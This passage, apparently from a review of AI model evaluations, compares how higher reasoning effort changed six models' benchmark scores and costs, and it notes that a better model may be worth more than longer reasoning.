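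Wu and colleagues also provide a cleaner test of reasoning than Kumar and colleagues' regression, because they changed the reasoning setting within the same model. Higher effort raised the overall scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. The average gains were largest for taking initiative (8.4 points) and emotional intelligence (6.9). Both settings used some reasoning, so the test doesn't compare reasoning with none. Higher effort also cost up to 4.8 times as much. For a team on a fixed budget, switching to a better model could easily be worth more than paying for longer reasoning.
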